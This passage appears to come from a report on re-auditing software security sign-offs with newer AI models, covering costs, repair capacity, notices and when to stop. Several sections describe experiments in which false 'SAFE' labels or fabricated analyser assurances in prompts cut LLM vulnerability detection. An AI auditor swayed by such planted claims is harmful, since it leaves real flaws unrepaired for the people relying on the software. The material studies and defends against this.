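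Cloudflare runs large scans of its code backlog periodically rather than on every change, because scanning a complex repository takes hours (just over 14 in the worst case). It recommends smaller, cheaper tools for individual changes. When its system finds a flaw in shared code that an attacker might be able to reach, it automatically starts new searches in the programs that use that code.

In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, it did so partly because outside partners had scanned two of its projects with a Mythos model and produced unusually specific reports. AI-written vulnerability reports from strangers were also piling up, and the foundation preferred to run such scans itself. It now wants later scans to build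 on earlier results and track what has changed.

For an organisation with many old sign-offs, new models are the re-audit trigger that creates the most work, because they come out so often. The organisation can limit that work by first running each new model on the 60 sampled components. If the model finds the nine known flaws and nothing else, the rest of the archive can wait. If it also finds serious flaws in six more components, the archive's estimated overturn rate rises from 15% to 25%, and many components that weren't worth re-auditing before may be now. The organisation should keep the nine flaws private where it can, because a model may recognise published flaws from its training.

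After an assurance is reversed, the response that takes the least effort is to search the archive for the same mistake, including in components that other auditors passed. When the other triggers are in place, a fixed re-audit date is only a backup.

### Hiding the old verdict from the new auditor

A new auditor that is given the old auditor's report would probably work faster, but several experiments suggest that it would also overturn fewer wrong verdicts.

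*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to a re-audit. A small model had labelled 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules, and got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those 222 when it examined them without seeing the old labels, but only 25 when the prompt included the old label. Merely telling it that the item was a revision made almost no difference.

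That test did not involve code, and in a separate test of eight models, a low earlier score changed the marks for code reviews much less than those for summaries or factual answers. But in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found clear effects on vulnerability detection when they gave eight models the same functions with different introductions. Compared with a neutral introduction, one saying that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" lowered the share of vulnerable C and C++ functions detected by 12 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Qwen3 Coder Next, but hardly affected GPT 5.2. A milder statement, that the code had passed its security checks, lowered detection by 2 points for Claude and 5 for Qwen.

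Labels had the most influence when finding a flaw required following what a program does step by step, and less when the flaw had a recognisable pattern. Weak auditors probably miss more of the first kind, so an old verdict may do the most damage on the flaws a re-audit is meant to find.

Telling the new auditor that the old sign-off is in doubt isn't a solution. When Shahriar and colleagues labelled code "VULNERABLE", most models reported more flaws, but false alarms rose almost as much as correct detections. Some models correctly judged code vulnerable but named a flaw that wasn't there.

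Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied auditors that could check the earlier claims for themselves. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable and a repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors. The models received notes that seemed to come from a code analyser. Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a necessary check existed, or that an existing check was missing. Anyone reading the function could see that the false notes were wrong. One false note cited a line as the place where the program checks a number, but that line only returned an error code.

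False assurances lowered accuracy the most. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the largest drops, at 19 points each. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

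The models could have detected most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check the claims, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During ordinary audits, though, it disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers and a false assurance in only 28%. An old sign-off is an assurance, the kind of claim an auditor is likely to accept without checking.

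Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but by only 7 points on new functions, which could have been chance. Checking every claim in a separate call, then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted, was more dependable. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

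A blind first pass is not enough if the auditor can later change its verdict because of the old report. Liu and Gao also had the model give a verdict without notes, then read them and reconsider. This made true notes more useful, but it raised accuracy under false assurances by only 5 points. The organisation should save the blind findings and compare them with the old report in a separate step. If the old report contradicts a finding, someone should check that point against the code before dropping the finding.

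None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may be less easily swayed. But hiding a verdict takes little work. The organisation has to remove it from the instructions and from anything else that mentions an earlier approval, such as commit messages and comments. The auditor can still have the specification and a description of the likely threats. At Apache, scans with such a description cost about a fifth less than scans without one. These descriptions also contain assurances, for example that the project fully trusts a certain component, but Apache's security team checked each one against the code first.

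Apache's plan to give scans their earlier results can also work with a blind search. Cloudflare's system searches first, then matches the findings with existing records in a separate step that uses a different model. The organisation avoids handling the same flaw twice, and the auditor never sees which parts of the code somebody has already approved.

### When people check the results

People also defer to a verdict they have already seen. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that tested how well non-experts could judge an AI's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

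In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, with help from an AI chatbot. They scored 71% and would have done better by copying the AI. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This didn't raise their overall score, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

People had much more time in the second experiment, in which 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they saw the AI's answer, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They scored 73% to 74%. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second group of recruits, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

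Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, which is weak support for blind review, but their individual scores were much more spread out. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored below 60%. The scores of the 106 were close to the AI's own, which suggests that many of them were mostly following it. Ten people are too few to prove much, and they weren't part of the random assignment.

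A reviewer who defers to the AI adds little as a second opinion, even after careful research. So in a re-audit, it is better to ask the reviewer whether the code contains a particular flaw than whether the old sign-off was right. If a dispute remains, the reviewer should see the best argument for each side.

### More findings than people can fix

The strongest objection to re-auditing is that software teams already know about more flaws than they can repair, so another search would seem to do little except add to the backlog. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects. As far as it knew, developers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%.

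The figures show queues at several stages. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic says this human review limits the rate of disclosure. Developers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. The 12% probably makes repair look slower than it is, because patches take time and some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports to developers without outside review, and some of those may be false alarms.

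Well-funded teams can fix bugs faster in ways that a volunteer maintaining a library alone can't. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, with code from more than 100 people. Cloudflare's discovery system produced 20,799 findings, of which about 12,057 survived validation. After adding findings from another system and removing duplicates and minor or misdirected reports, Cloudflare had 7,245 for its engineers to act on. An AI drafts the repairs, but a person has to review each one. In a typical repository with 80 distinct bugs, Cloudflare aims to fix the ten most urgent within 5 days and the rest within 15 to 20.

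The objection is right about re-auditing a whole archive at once, but it is much weaker against re-auditing a sample of 60. In the example, that sample gives people nine serious flaws to fix and a good deal of information about the other 940 components. After that, the team can re-audit only as fast as it can make repairs. If it can fix ten serious flaws a month and the overturn rate is 15%, it should re-audit about 67 components a month. For the permission components, whose overturn rate is 29%, it should re-audit about 34. The components that wait will get a cheaper and probably better audit later.

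Those numbers leave out reports of less serious problems, which also take up time. Only 5 of the 45 vulnerabilities reported to curl in the OSS-Scanner batch were actual vulnerabilities. A team that expects a similar mix should re-audit fewer components or tell the auditor to report only serious flaws.

When repair time is the scarcest resource, it makes sense to order repairs by the harm avoided per day of work. A confirmed flaw with a 2% chance of causing a $2 million loss has an expected harm of $40,000, so a ten-day repair avoids $4,000 per day. A flaw with $15,000 of expected harm that takes one day to fix should come first. Apache ranks its reports by how people actually use the software, because fixing a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches isn't the best use of volunteers' time.

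Some of the flaws found will still go unrepaired for months, and the organisation has to protect the list of them because it would be valuable to an attacker. But knowing about a flaw is useful even before anyone fixes it, because the owner can switch off the affected feature and other teams can avoid building on the component.

### Safeguards and notice in the meantime

A safeguard lowers the chance of harm without removing the flaw. Suppose putting a component behind a company login reduces the chance that a flaw causes harm from 2% to 0.5%. With an overturn rate of 15% and a possible loss of $2 million, the login reduces the expected loss by $4,500. If it costs $1,000, it is a better first step than a $5,000 re-audit, which would save only another $1,500 once the login is in place. Other safeguards include limiting what a component can reach, watching it more closely, and requiring a human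 review before anyone uses it for something new.

The best safeguards block a whole kind of attack. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, which are shared templates for objects in the browser's privileged code. Mozilla stopped repairing these escapes one at a time and froze the templates by default. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it found that the change had defeated many attempts to use the same route. If a sample shows that an old auditor was especially bad at finding one kind of flaw, a change like this protects all the affected components, including those nobody has re-audited.

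When a flaw in a component is confirmed, its users need to know what to do, but the technical details should usually wait until a repair or safeguard is ready. Apache, for example, first sends sensitive findings to a project's private security list. When a sample shows that an auditor was weak, everyone who relies on its sign-offs should be told, even if their own component wasn't in the sample. That notice can go out at once because it doesn't help attackers find any particular flaw.

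A useful notice includes the auditor's name, the dates and the kinds of flaw concerned. In the example, it would report that 7 of 24 sampled permission components had serious flaws and that the old sign-offs should no longer count as evidence about permissions. It would also include the date of the new audit for the remaining components. Customers should get the result for the other components too, so that they don't discard sign-offs that are still useful evidence. The organisation can forbid new uses of the old permission sign-offs immediately and allow more time for existing uses, as in the staged withdrawal of certificates.

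Customers may later want proof that the organisation didn't hide what it knew. Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash.

### When to stop

Within a single component, the question is whether to run the auditor again. Cloudflare divides each repository by area of code and kind of attack, then sends the AI back to thinly covered combinations until it stops finding anything. Each extra pass costs about half as much as the first. Suppose the first pass costs $1,000 and each pass finds half of the flaws that remain within the auditor's reach. If there are 80, the cost per flaw develops like this:

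| Pass | Cost | New flaws | Cost per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000 | 40 | $25 |
| 2 | $500 | 20 | $25 |
| 3 | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| 4 | $500 | 5 | $100 |

The second pass costs no more per flaw found than the first, so it is worth running. From the third pass on, the cost per flaw doubles with each pass, and at some point the money is better spent on the next component.

A re-audit that finds nothing is a reason to stop re-auditing only if the auditor actually searched the code. Cloudflare found that a temporary fault at the model's provider could arrive as ordinary text, which led Cloudflare's software to record a failed search as finished. It now reruns any search that ends with no findings. An organisation can also plant a known flaw in a copy of the code and check that the auditor reports it.

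The organisation should stop re-auditing the archive when re-auditing the next component in the ranking would save less than it costs. It needs to update the overturn rate as it goes, because the worst groups come first. Suppose it has re-audited all 400 permission components, then re-audits a fresh random sample of 60 from the other 600 and finds no reversals. The overturn rate among those 600 is probably no more than 5%. If a serious flaw in a component would have a 2% chance of causing a $2 million loss, re-auditing that component would save at most about $2,000. If the re-audit costs $2,500, the organisation can leave such components alone, even though up to 30 of the 600 may have a serious flaw that the new auditor could find. It should still re-audit any component where a flaw could do much more damage, and repeat the calculation when prices fall or a new model does better on the sample.
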